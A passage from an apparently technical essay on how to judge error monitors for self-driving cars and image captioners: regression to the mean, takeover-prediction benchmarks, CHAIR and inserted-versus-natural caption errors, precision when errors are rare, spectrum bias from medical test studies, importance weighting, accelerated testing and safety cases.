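| The rest (588) | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | 98 | 104 |
| All (888) | 28.0 m | 26.4 m | 144 | 136 |

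The pattern does not prove that luck is responsible, because steering might help on hard clips and do slight harm on easy ones. A second unsteered run of the 300 clips would help distinguish between these explanations, but Karnik and colleagues report no such run, so they have not controlled for regression to the mean. They stress that the selection criterion depends only on the unsteered car. This rules out choosing clips to favour steering, but it does not prevent regression to the mean.

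Selection probably does not explain the whole improvement, however. The improvement in distance over all 888 clips is statistically significant, and no selection affects it. Collisions were about as common in the subset (15%) as elsewhere (17%), so choosing clips by distance did not pick out the unlucky crashes, and a rerun would not necessarily have produced fewer. A simpler method, which writes four versions of the reasoning and uses the best, had 46 collisions on the subset, the same as the unsteered car, while the steered car had 32. Neither steering nor the simpler method was used to choose the clips, so comparing these two is fairer. Over all the clips, collisions fell from 144 to 136, which was not a significant change.

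DriveAlignBench's challenge set avoids regression to the mean, even though it was selected for its failures. Its monitors evaluate recorded trajectories, so the car never drives the scenario again. Regression to the mean would return if someone built a set from cases that one monitor had missed and used it to show that a new monitor was better.

### When the driver takes over

Road-test logs also record when a self-driving car gets into difficulty, so nobody has to label these cases afterwards. The log records a disengagement when the car hands control back to the driver or the driver takes over. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on three months of logs from BMW research vehicles to predict disengagements. Its only inputs were the car's state, such as its speed, and the number of objects detected.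 They report more than 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead.

A follow-up the same year, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, added camera images. On 14 hours of driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%. According to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the researchers analysed around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene.

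These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common disengagements were in the test data. If all 2,500 had happened during 14 hours of continuous driving, there would have been one every 20 seconds. The 14 hours seem more likely to consist of short extracts. Ten seconds before each of 2,500 disengagements, plus the same amount of uneventful driving, would come to almost exactly 14 hours. In that case, half of the test cases would be failures, and an accuracy of 85% would mean a recall of about 90%. A false positive rate of 20% would be a problem on an ordinary drive, because a monitor that gave a verdict every ten seconds would raise about 72 false alarms an hour.

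The same group later collected more than 2,600 disengagements over six months for *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which predicts them from the car's planned trajectories. The method improved on earlier ones by about 3%.

A disengagement is only a rough sign of an error. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the car detects a problem, from active ones, in which the driver steps in although the car has detected nothing. A monitor that predicts passive disengagements may only be learning when the car's existing checks will be triggered. Active disengagements are more interesting, but they depend on the driver's judgment and attention. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong. If an inattentive driver misses a mistake, the log records it as successful driving. The paper adds that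 better automation probably makes drivers worse at stepping in when needed, in which case these labels will become less reliable as cars improve.

The method in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) has a similar weakness. It counts a failure whenever a driving model's prediction differs from what the human driver did, which assumes the human was right.

Takeover data can also contain a shortcut that lets a program appear to predict a takeover when it is only detecting one that has already begun. A driver usually takes over by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel, and these movements appear in the data shortly before the system switches off. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut directly in *BATON*. They collected recordings from people using driver assistance in their own cars and built a benchmark from 162 hours of driving with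 1,793 takeovers.

One test measured how much the driver's inputs mattered by running the same kind of program with and without them. In the version without them, the recording also had to end at least a second before the driver acted. Average precision was 0.478 with the inputs, compared with 0.120 for random scores, and 0.056 without them, compared with 0.035. Longer recordings, cabin video and larger models hardly helped. At one false alarm an hour, the best program caught 28% of takeovers with the driver's inputs and at most 2% without them.

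This seems to contradict the BMW results because the two measure different things. One false alarm an hour is a far stricter limit than a false positive rate of 20%. Drivers also started 92.5% of the takeovers in BATON, and some presumably just wanted to turn off the road. No monitor could predict those takeovers from the traffic ahead, and they are not failures of the system.

Takeover studies can guard against this shortcut by choosing moments when the driver has not yet acted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines 1,887 episodes in which the gap to the vehicle ahead was closing and the driver had given no input for three seconds. The system was disengaged in 308 of them. The set therefore includes many similar moments without a takeover, which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate.

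### Counting invented objects

Captioners make mistakes far more often than cars crash, and in 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues found a way to count some of them automatically. Their measure, CHAIR, checks the objects that a caption mentions against those in the photograph, according to COCO's annotations and the captions that people wrote for it. It has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

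CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

A photograph shows a man and a dog on a bench, and its caption is "A man and a dog sit on a bench next to a bicycle". The caption mentions four objects and one of them, the bicycle, is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/4, or 25%. If a second caption, "A cat sleeps on a sofa", is correct, the two captions together mention six objects. CHAIRᵢ is then 1/6, or 17%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%, because one of the two captions contains an invented object.

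CHAIR was made to measure captioners, but it can also supply labels for testing a monitor, because it identifies which captions contain an invented object. It covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. Mailboxes are not included, so CHAIR would not flag Gilpin's mailbox crossing the street. It also does not detect wrong colours, numbers or actions, so the score would be the same if the dog in the example were standing under the bench.

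CHAIRₛ also depends heavily on caption length. If each object a captioner mentions has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being invented, 14% of captions with three objects will contain an invented object, compared with 64% of captions with twenty. Recent models can write paragraph-long captions, and a single label for the whole caption becomes less informative as captions get longer.

To find a broader range of errors, people have to read the captions. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected captions from a variety of vision-language models and had annotators mark whether each contained an error, what type it was and which part of the text was wrong. They found that models used as error detectors tend to accept sentences near the beginning of a caption whether or not they are correct. If captioning models make more of their mistakes towards the end, a test that inserts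 errors at random positions could easily give a different score from one with natural errors.

Annotators could also count how many of the errors collected from a captioner conflict with common sense, which Gilpin's hand-written sentences could not show.

### The same detectors on inserted and natural errors

*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on inserted errors. It tests the same models on both inserted errors and errors collected from running models. Given a picture and a long caption, the models must mark exactly which words are wrong. They are scored by F1, calculated over individual words or word fragments.

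| Detector | F1, inserted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Both scores fall by a factor of more than six. No model did well on natural errors, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, had a precision of 15% and a recall of 16%. Misread signs and other text in the picture were relatively easy to find. The hardest errors to find were those that fit the setting, presumably such as mentioning a cup on a table that has none. A captioner mentions such objects because they are usually there, and a detector trained on similar data is likely to have the same bias. There is no particular reason for an inserted error to match that bias.

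Some of the gap could come from prevalence, since F1 depends on it. Suppose Gemini's precision and recall on inserted errors were both 64%. For its F1 to fall to 0.10 with the same recall and false alarm rate, wrong words would have to be about 30 times rarer in the captions with natural errors. That is a large difference, so prevalence is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Scoring detectors on the exact words they mark also favours inserted errors over natural ones. When a program changes "red" to "blue", the wrong word is known. But if a captioning model describes a woman as handing a book to a child when she is reading it to him, people may disagree on whether the error is "handing", "handing a book" or the whole phrase, and the detector loses points if it marks different words from the annotator. Scoring one annotator's marks against another's would show how high F1 on natural errors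 can reasonably go.

The detectors' ranking was nevertheless very similar on the two kinds of error, and the paper concludes that inserted errors are good enough for comparing detectors. This is reasonable for general-purpose models that have not been trained on inserted errors, but it would be less safe for a detector that has, like the CLIP model that Hsieh and colleagues trained on swapped words. Inserted errors are also easier to obtain for new kinds of picture. *ALOHa* (2024), for example, criticises FOIL-COCO for favouring methods built around COCO, and makes 2,500 new test pairs by replacing words in captions from another collection.

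### The price of natural errors

DriveAlignBench shows roughly how much labeling a reliable estimate would take. To estimate a recall of about 78% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 66 unsafe trajectories. In the main set, 9 of 150 pairs were both unsafe and reliably reasoned, so at that rate they would have to label about 1,100 pairs. Searching hazardous scenes is quicker, since 117 of them yielded 15 cases, but it would still take more than 500 scenes. The researchers would also need safe cases from the same scenes. One person has to study video and a trajectory for each label, and ideally a second person checks it.

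Language models can label faster, but their labels are still open to dispute. Opus 5 accepted 76% of Alpamayo's reasoning in Karnik and colleagues' test, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 68% in the smaller sample. The human annotators of DriveAlignBench accepted 67%. These rates differ partly because the scenes differ and partly because unclear cases are treated differently. If the reasoning mentions a slower vehicle ahead and the images do not show whether it is slower, Yu and colleagues count the claim as a failure. Karnik and colleagues drop the example, which removes cases that a monitor in a car would still have to judge.

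Natural errors are also specific to the model that made them. NVIDIA released a successor to Alpamayo 1.5 in August 2026, and it may make different kinds of mistakes. Yu and colleagues would have to run the new model, collect new pairs and label them by hand again. For the detector that missed people, a program could label the errors of any later version overnight, because the people's positions are already recorded. Nobody has a comparable record of every claim a driving model might make about a scene.

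## From a score on curated cases to performance in use

Engineers who install a monitor want to know how many errors it will catch and how many of its alarms will be real. A score on a curated set doesn't directly measure either, because errors in use are usually rarer than in the set and may be of different kinds.

### Precision when errors are rare

Let r be a monitor's recall, f its false alarm rate and p the prevalence of errors. Out of N cases, pN are errors, and the monitor flags r·p·N of them. The other (1 − p)N cases are acceptable, and it flags f·(1 − p)·N of those. Precision is the share of all these alarms that are real errors, and N cancels out:

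precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

On Gilpin's hand-written descriptions, r was 0.84 and f was 0.20. The table applies these rates to 100,000 cases. The two lower prevalences are illustrative, not measured.

| Prevalence | Real errors flagged | Acceptable cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,000 | 10,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 840 | 19,800 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 | 19,980 | 0.4% |

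At one error in a thousand, somebody who looked into every alarm would find one real error for about every 240 alarms.

The same formula is easier to use with odds, the number of errors for each acceptable case:

odds that an alarm is real = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

Gilpin's monitor has an r/f of 4.2, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 4.2 at any prevalence. The best monitor that Yu and colleagues tested on Alpamayo's plans had a recall of 78% and a false alarm rate of 20% for danger, a ratio of 3.9. Its precision was only 28%, compared with 81% for Gilpin's monitor, but on a set where 9% of the cases are errors, Gilpin's monitor would have a precision of 29%. Nearly all of the gap in precision therefore comes from the make-up of the test sets, though this doesn't rank the two monitors, because they do different jobs. Testing on natural errors doesn't remove the problem either.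 If one plan in a thousand were unsafe, the precision of Yu and colleagues' monitor would also be about 0.4%.

Suppose an engineer wants half of all alarms to be real at one error in a thousand. The odds must then equal 1, so:

f = r·p / (1 − p) = 0.84 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.084%

This is about 240 times lower than the 20% that Gilpin measured. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a team needs a run of acceptable cases without a single false alarm. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for test drives gives the length of the run:

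n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00084) ≈ 3,600

If one false alarm occurs, the number of acceptable cases needed rises to about 5,600. Fifty is far too few. Even if Gilpin's monitor had accepted all 50 reasonable descriptions, its false alarm rate could still have been 5.8%, and at that rate only 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

"One in a thousand" also needs a unit. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one plan in a thousand were bad and the monitor had the rates just calculated, it would raise about 30 real alarms and 30 false ones every hour, and passengers wouldn't put up with a car that braked for all of them. An engineer has to measure prevalence, recall and the false alarm rate over the same unit, because a figure per plan can't be compared with a figure per trip.

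### When the mix of errors changes

The calculation so far assumes that recall is the same in use as in the test. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of one type of error and 50% of all others, and that the easy type makes up a tenth of real errors. Its recall in use is then:

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 54%

The same monitor would have scored 70% on a test set with equal numbers of both types of error, and 86% on one where nine out of ten errors were the easy type.

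An engineer who doesn't know the mix of error types can still say that recall in use lies between 50% and 90%, as long as every real error belongs to one of the types tested and the monitor does as well on each type as it did in the test. This range is wide, but it is less misleading than an average based on proportions that somebody picked for convenience.

The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of acceptable cases. The language-model monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues tested in a simulator had a false alarm rate of 9% at ordinary stop signs and 46% at ordinary traffic lights, so its rate on a real route would depend on how many junctions had lights rather than stop signs.

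The mix of cases can also differ within a failure type. "Missed pedestrian" covers both a person standing in front of the car at noon and one half hidden behind a van at dusk. If the people who build a test set choose clear examples, they will probably overestimate the monitor's recall, even if the set has the right number of pedestrians.

### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they too need to know whether a test that works on clear cases will work on ordinary patients. In a case-control study of a diagnostic test, researchers separately recruit people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. In a cohort study, they test everyone who arrives with a suspected disease and find out who has it.

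The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains why the two designs give different results. The patients in a case-control study tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises recall (called sensitivity in medicine). The controls tend to be unusually healthy, which lowers the false alarm rate. Doctors call this distortion spectrum bias because the study leaves out the middle of the spectrum from clearly ill to clearly well.

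In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of such choices by comparing the designs and results of 184 studies, covering 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. According to the radiology review, they found that case-control designs overestimated performance threefold compared with cohort designs.

"Threefold" does not mean that recall was three times too high. The usual measure in this research, which *Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews* also uses, is the diagnostic odds ratio. It combines recall and the false alarm rate in one number:

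diagnostic odds ratio = [r / (1 − r)] / [f / (1 − f)]

For Gilpin's monitor, the odds ratio is 5.25 / 0.25, or 21. If the true value were a third of that, 7, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, recall would be 64% instead of 84%. That is a serious loss, but the rarity of errors reduces precision far more. Going from an evenly split set to one error in a thousand cases lowers precision from 81% to 0.42%, and the lower recall then reduces it to 0.32%.

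Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, each pooling the studies of one test. They also concluded that a flawed design can distort measured accuracy, but by an amount that differs between situations. They found that the effect of a case-control design varied between meta-analyses, while the effects of most other flaws they examined showed almost no variation.

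Reviews of single tests show that the effect can be uneven. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled the results of nine studies, then removed four that had recruited controls who were not suspected of having the disease. Overall accuracy stayed much the same, but recall in the remaining five studies was 80% with a confidence interval of 59% to 92%, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports the probability that a blood test ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random control. This was 0.90 in six trials whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in four trials where all the controls were ill with something similar. The review calls the two results similar but did not test the difference for significance.

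The comparison with safety monitors holds best for hand-written sets. Gilpin wrote the unreasonable descriptions and the reasonable ones separately, much as a case-control study recruits its two groups, and a mailbox crossing the street is an obvious example of an unreasonable one. The radiology review extends the warning to medical AI, citing an argument that case-control tests force every case into one of two classes and leave out conditions that only look like the disease. In driving, the equivalent would be an acceptable plan that looks wrong, such as crossing a solid line to get around a parked van.

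But the threefold figure is an average over medical tests, so it can't be used to correct a monitor's score. A comparable figure for monitors would require testing many of them on both curated and natural cases, as *DetailVerifyBench* did for a handful of caption checkers. Curated cases can also understate a monitor's performance. *SugarCrepe* filtered out the captions that were easiest to recognise as wrong, so a monitor could do better on a captioner's real mistakes. This bias is rare in medicine, because nobody selects patients for being hard to diagnose.

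Doctors also usually test people who already have symptoms, so the disease may be fairly common among those tested. A monitor checks every output, which is closer to screening a healthy population.

### Weighting cases by how often they occur

If researchers know how the proportions in a test set differ from those in use, they can correct for the difference. They give each case x a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in the test set

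A case that is ten times as common in the test set as on the road gets a weight of 0.1.

Suppose that a test set contains 200 acceptable scenes, 100 in rain and 100 in dry weather, and that the monitor raises false alarms on 30 of the rainy scenes and 4 of the dry ones. The unweighted false alarm rate is 34/200, or 17%. If it rains during 5% of real driving, a rainy scene gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a dry one a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The rate in use is then:

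(30 × 0.1 + 4 × 1.9) / 200 = 5.3%

The formula for precision at a new prevalence is an example of weighting. It gives every error one weight and every acceptable case another.

Weighting works best when researchers set the proportions themselves by sampling from a complete record. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* makes this point about medical tests. In an ordinary case-control study, patients and controls come from a population of unknown size, so researchers cannot work out how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill. In a nested study, they draw both groups from a cohort of known size, so they can scale the results up to the whole cohort.

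A team could do the same with a driving log. Suppose a car records a million plans and the monitor flags 2,000 of them. The team checks all 2,000 and finds that 1,000 are bad. It then checks a random sample of 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged plans and finds 3 bad ones. Each sampled plan represents about 200 unflagged plans, so the monitor missed roughly 600 bad plans. By checking 7,000 plans instead of a million, the team can estimate the monitor's recall as 1,000/1,600, or about 63%.

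The estimate is rough, however, because it depends on three cases, and their large weight multiplies their uncertainty. A chance difference of one case in either direction would have moved the result by several points, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 36% to 89%.

### Accelerated driving tests

Weighting also lets researchers test a car in traffic more dangerous than real traffic. Shuo Feng, who described the curse of rarity with Henry Liu, published such a test in *Nature* in 2023 with colleagues at the University of Michigan. They call the method dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it is "dense" here because the researchers removed the uneventful parts of the training data.

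The method trains the vehicles around the car under test. Mcity, the university's test site for automated vehicles, explains that the team removes the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps the moments when the car must react, such as when a driver runs a red light. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the car under test encounters rare events more often as a result, which makes testing much cheaper.

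The raw crash rate from such traffic is too high, so researchers have to weight it. In a made-up example, human drivers run a red light at one junction crossing in 100,000, and simulated drivers do so at one in 100. Each simulated red-light violation then gets a weight of 0.001, the human rate divided by the simulated rate. In 10,000 crossings, another driver runs the light about 100 times, and the car under test crashes in 5 of those cases. The raw crash rate is one in 2,000 crossings, but the weighted rate is 5 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in 2 million. With ordinary traffic, the researchers would have had to simulate about 10 million crossings to see five such crashes.

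A monitor could run during the same test. Its recall would be the weighted share of crashes it warned of, and its false alarm rate would be the weighted share of safe crossings in which it gave a warning.

The result is only as accurate as the model of human driving used to set the weights. If real drivers run red lights three times as often as the researchers assumed, the true rate of these crashes is three times the estimate. Liu and Feng acknowledged in 2022 that such behaviour is hard to model because it is so rare that a small absolute error in its probability can greatly affect the result.

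Long drives also make the estimate less reliable, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all the decisions that other road users make in it. Suppose that the weight of a single decision averages 1 and its square averages 1.1, so the weight varies only a little. Over 10 independent decisions, the average square of the product is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Over 100 decisions, it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. A few drives then have nearly all of the weight, and the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the test happens to include one of them. Liu and Feng warn that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and say that most earlier methods could therefore handle only short scenes with few road users. Changing the traffic only at critical moments helps, because every unchanged decision has a weight of exactly 1 and doesn't affect the product.

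### Cases that have no weight

For many curated sets, nobody can calculate the weights. The numerator is the probability that a case occurs in use, and no survey records how often a captioner writes that a hamburger crosses the street or how often a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic cone. For sets that people wrote or selected by hand, the denominator, which is the probability that a case enters the set, is unknown too. Yu and colleagues, for example, picked plans for variety, so they can't calculate this probability for any given plan.

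A failure missing from the set is a worse problem than one that is over- or underrepresented, because there is no case to reweight. Weighting can make rain count for more or less, but if the set contains no fallen mattresses, no weighting will show how the monitor responds to one.

The possible effect is easy to calculate if one knows how large the gap is. Let R be the correctly weighted recall for the types of error in the set, and m the share of real errors that belong to none of those types. The monitor may catch none of these errors or all of them, so:

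(1 − m) × R ≤ recall in use ≤ (1 − m) × R + m

With R at 90% and m at 30%, recall in use lies anywhere between 63% and 93%.

Estimating m requires natural errors, which researchers can collect as a random sample from a running system. They then count how many fit none of the types in their set. If all 60 errors in a sample fit one of those types, m is below 5% with 95% confidence. This check does not require running the monitor, and a few dozen errors are enough to reveal a large gap. But the result applies only to the system, roads and conditions that the sample came from, and a new version of the driving model may fail in new ways.

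### False alarms on ordinary driving

Researchers can measure the false alarm rate directly, without weights. Acceptable cases are plentiful in ordinary driving, so a team can run the monitor on recorded drives and check only the cases it flags. If errors are rare, most of these alarms will be false. Even before checking them, the team can put an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If the monitor flags 0.5% of all cases and 0.1% of cases are errors, the rate is between 0.4% and just over 0.5%.

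A team can therefore realistically collect the 3,600 acceptable cases needed for the earlier claim. At one case every ten seconds, they amount to ten hours of driving, compared with the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths. The ten hours need to come from many different drives, because neighbouring clips share the same road, weather and light, so a monitor that copes with one will probably cope with the next.

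False alarm rates from curated scenes are a poor substitute for false alarm rates in use. For example, at the same setting, SelfOracle's false alarm rate was 12% in simulated bad weather but 4.6% in normal conditions.

Recall still has to be measured on a set of errors, and it helps if researchers report it separately for each type of error. An operator whose cars drive mostly at night can then weight each type's recall by how common she estimates that type to be for her cars, and update the weights when she learns more. Separate results need more cases, though, because with 30 errors of a given type and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

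### A monitor in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test scores are factors in its calculation of how often something dangerous will happen. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) works through such a calculation for a car that approaches a stopped car from behind and fails to detect it.

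The object detector is YOLOv5, which anyone can download, and the images come from the driving dataset BDD100K. For each image, the monitor takes as input the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast, rather than looking for cars itself. During training, it groups similar conditions and learns a rule for whether the detector is reliable in each group. It is called a fuzzy monitor because an image can belong to a group to varying degrees.

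Training produced ten groups, and the detector was unreliable in two of them. One consists of very dark images of city streets on clear nights. The researchers excluded both groups from the conditions in which the car may drive itself. They then multiplied three numbers for the remaining conditions:

- The car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and 10 images a second, it covers 1.1 metres per image, so the rate is 0.0022 per image.
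- The detector misses the stopped car with a probability of 0.232.
- Every miss leads to a crash, so the last factor is 1.

0.0022 × 0.232 × 1 ≈ 0.00051 crashes per image

Taken literally, this is a crash every 2.2 kilometres, or about every three minutes. Salvi and colleagues let the user set the acceptable limit and want a safety expert to review the result.

The assumption that every miss causes a crash is deliberately cautious, and it is also the most doubtful part of the calculation. In the scenario the researchers adopted, the car's software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, and a crash takes 5 more misses. If successive misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.232¹⁴, or about one in a billion, but if a detector that misses the car once always keeps missing it, the probability stays at 0.232. The result can therefore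 vary by a factor of more than 100 million, depending on how misses cluster in time. Tests on individual images can't measure this clustering. The true probability is probably far from both extremes, since a car that is hard to see in one image is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later.

The rate of dangerous situations is uncertain too. The calculation assumes one stopped car every 500 metres, which would be much too low for a traffic jam. The researchers expected the share of images with a dangerous miss to stay within the calculated 0.05%, but it was about 0.5% in their validation images. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because photographs of city streets often show a car close ahead. Still, the difference illustrates how much the estimate depends on the rate of dangerous situations, which testing the detector or monitor can't measure.

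The 0.232 is the detector's error rate, not the monitor's. The monitor has contributed to the calculation only by helping to decide which conditions to exclude. If it also runs in the car and somebody wants credit for its alarms, the calculation needs another factor:

crash rate = rate of situations × detector's misses × (1 − monitor's recall) × crashes per unflagged miss

A recall of 84% would reduce the result to about 0.00008 per image, but only if that is the recall for missed stopped cars in the permitted conditions, not an average over a curated set of assorted errors. Darkness or glare may cause the monitor and the detector to fail together. The car must also respond to the alarm in time.

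Salvi and colleagues also tested this use of the monitor and compared it with other programs they trained on the same data. They report their results as shares of all images, which convert as follows.

| Monitor | Recall, dangerous misses | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 3% |

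The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, so including it in the calculation would not change the crash rate. The paper nevertheless concludes that the monitor can improve safety without making the detector much less available. It attributes the small gain to the exclusion of some conditions, which left the monitor less to catch, but the remaining misses were ten times as common as the safety case allowed. At 10 images a second, even a 3% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every three seconds, unless the alarms came in clusters.

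These recall estimates are all imprecise. The permitted conditions covered 87% of the 2,626 validation images, and 0.5% of those is about 11 images. A monitor with a true recall of 20% on dangerous misses would catch none in a sample of 11 about one time in twelve.

In the safety case, the researchers make two further assumptions that resemble the gaps in a curated set. They assume that they have covered every relevant way of missing a stopped car, and that another monitor, which they did not build, will detect when the car leaves the permitted conditions.

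### Tests that need no rate

One can object that all of this is too much to require of curated tests, since many of their uses do not involve a rate. Medicine gives this objection some support. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) note that researchers are advised against case-control designs except at the very start of evaluating a test. But Hyde and colleagues used one to study hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss was so rare in this group that they felt they had no choice.

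A curated case can refute a claim even if we don't know how common the case is. If a developer says that a monitor stops every plan to drive at a detected pedestrian, one counterexample is enough to refute it. Gilpin's hamburger case exposed a bad link in the database, and would have done so even if no captioner ever wrote such a sentence. But if the developer says that the monitor misses only 1% of errors on the road, a higher miss rate on curated cases doesn't refute the claim, because the test set may be unusually hard.

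Curated cases are also good at catching regressions, which are faults introduced by a change to something that used to work. A team can rerun the same cases after every update, and any case that newly fails needs an explanation, whatever its prevalence. Rare cases are especially valuable because road tests might not reveal the fault for years. It makes sense to search for failures as aggressively as possible when testing for regressions. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failure cases, which is useful even without weights for them.

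Comparing two designs on the same cases is also efficient, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose a new version of a monitor corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes and makes 2 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. So a hundred cases can be enough to choose between two versions, though that is far too few to estimate a low false alarm rate.

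This use is the hardest to separate from the question of how often each type of error occurs. If the new version is better on every type of error and raises no more false alarms, it is better whatever the mix of errors and however common they are. But if it catches more pasted animals and fewer real obstacles, the choice depends on how common each is. For example, a team that picked embedding density for its score on pasted objects would have done badly on photographed ones.
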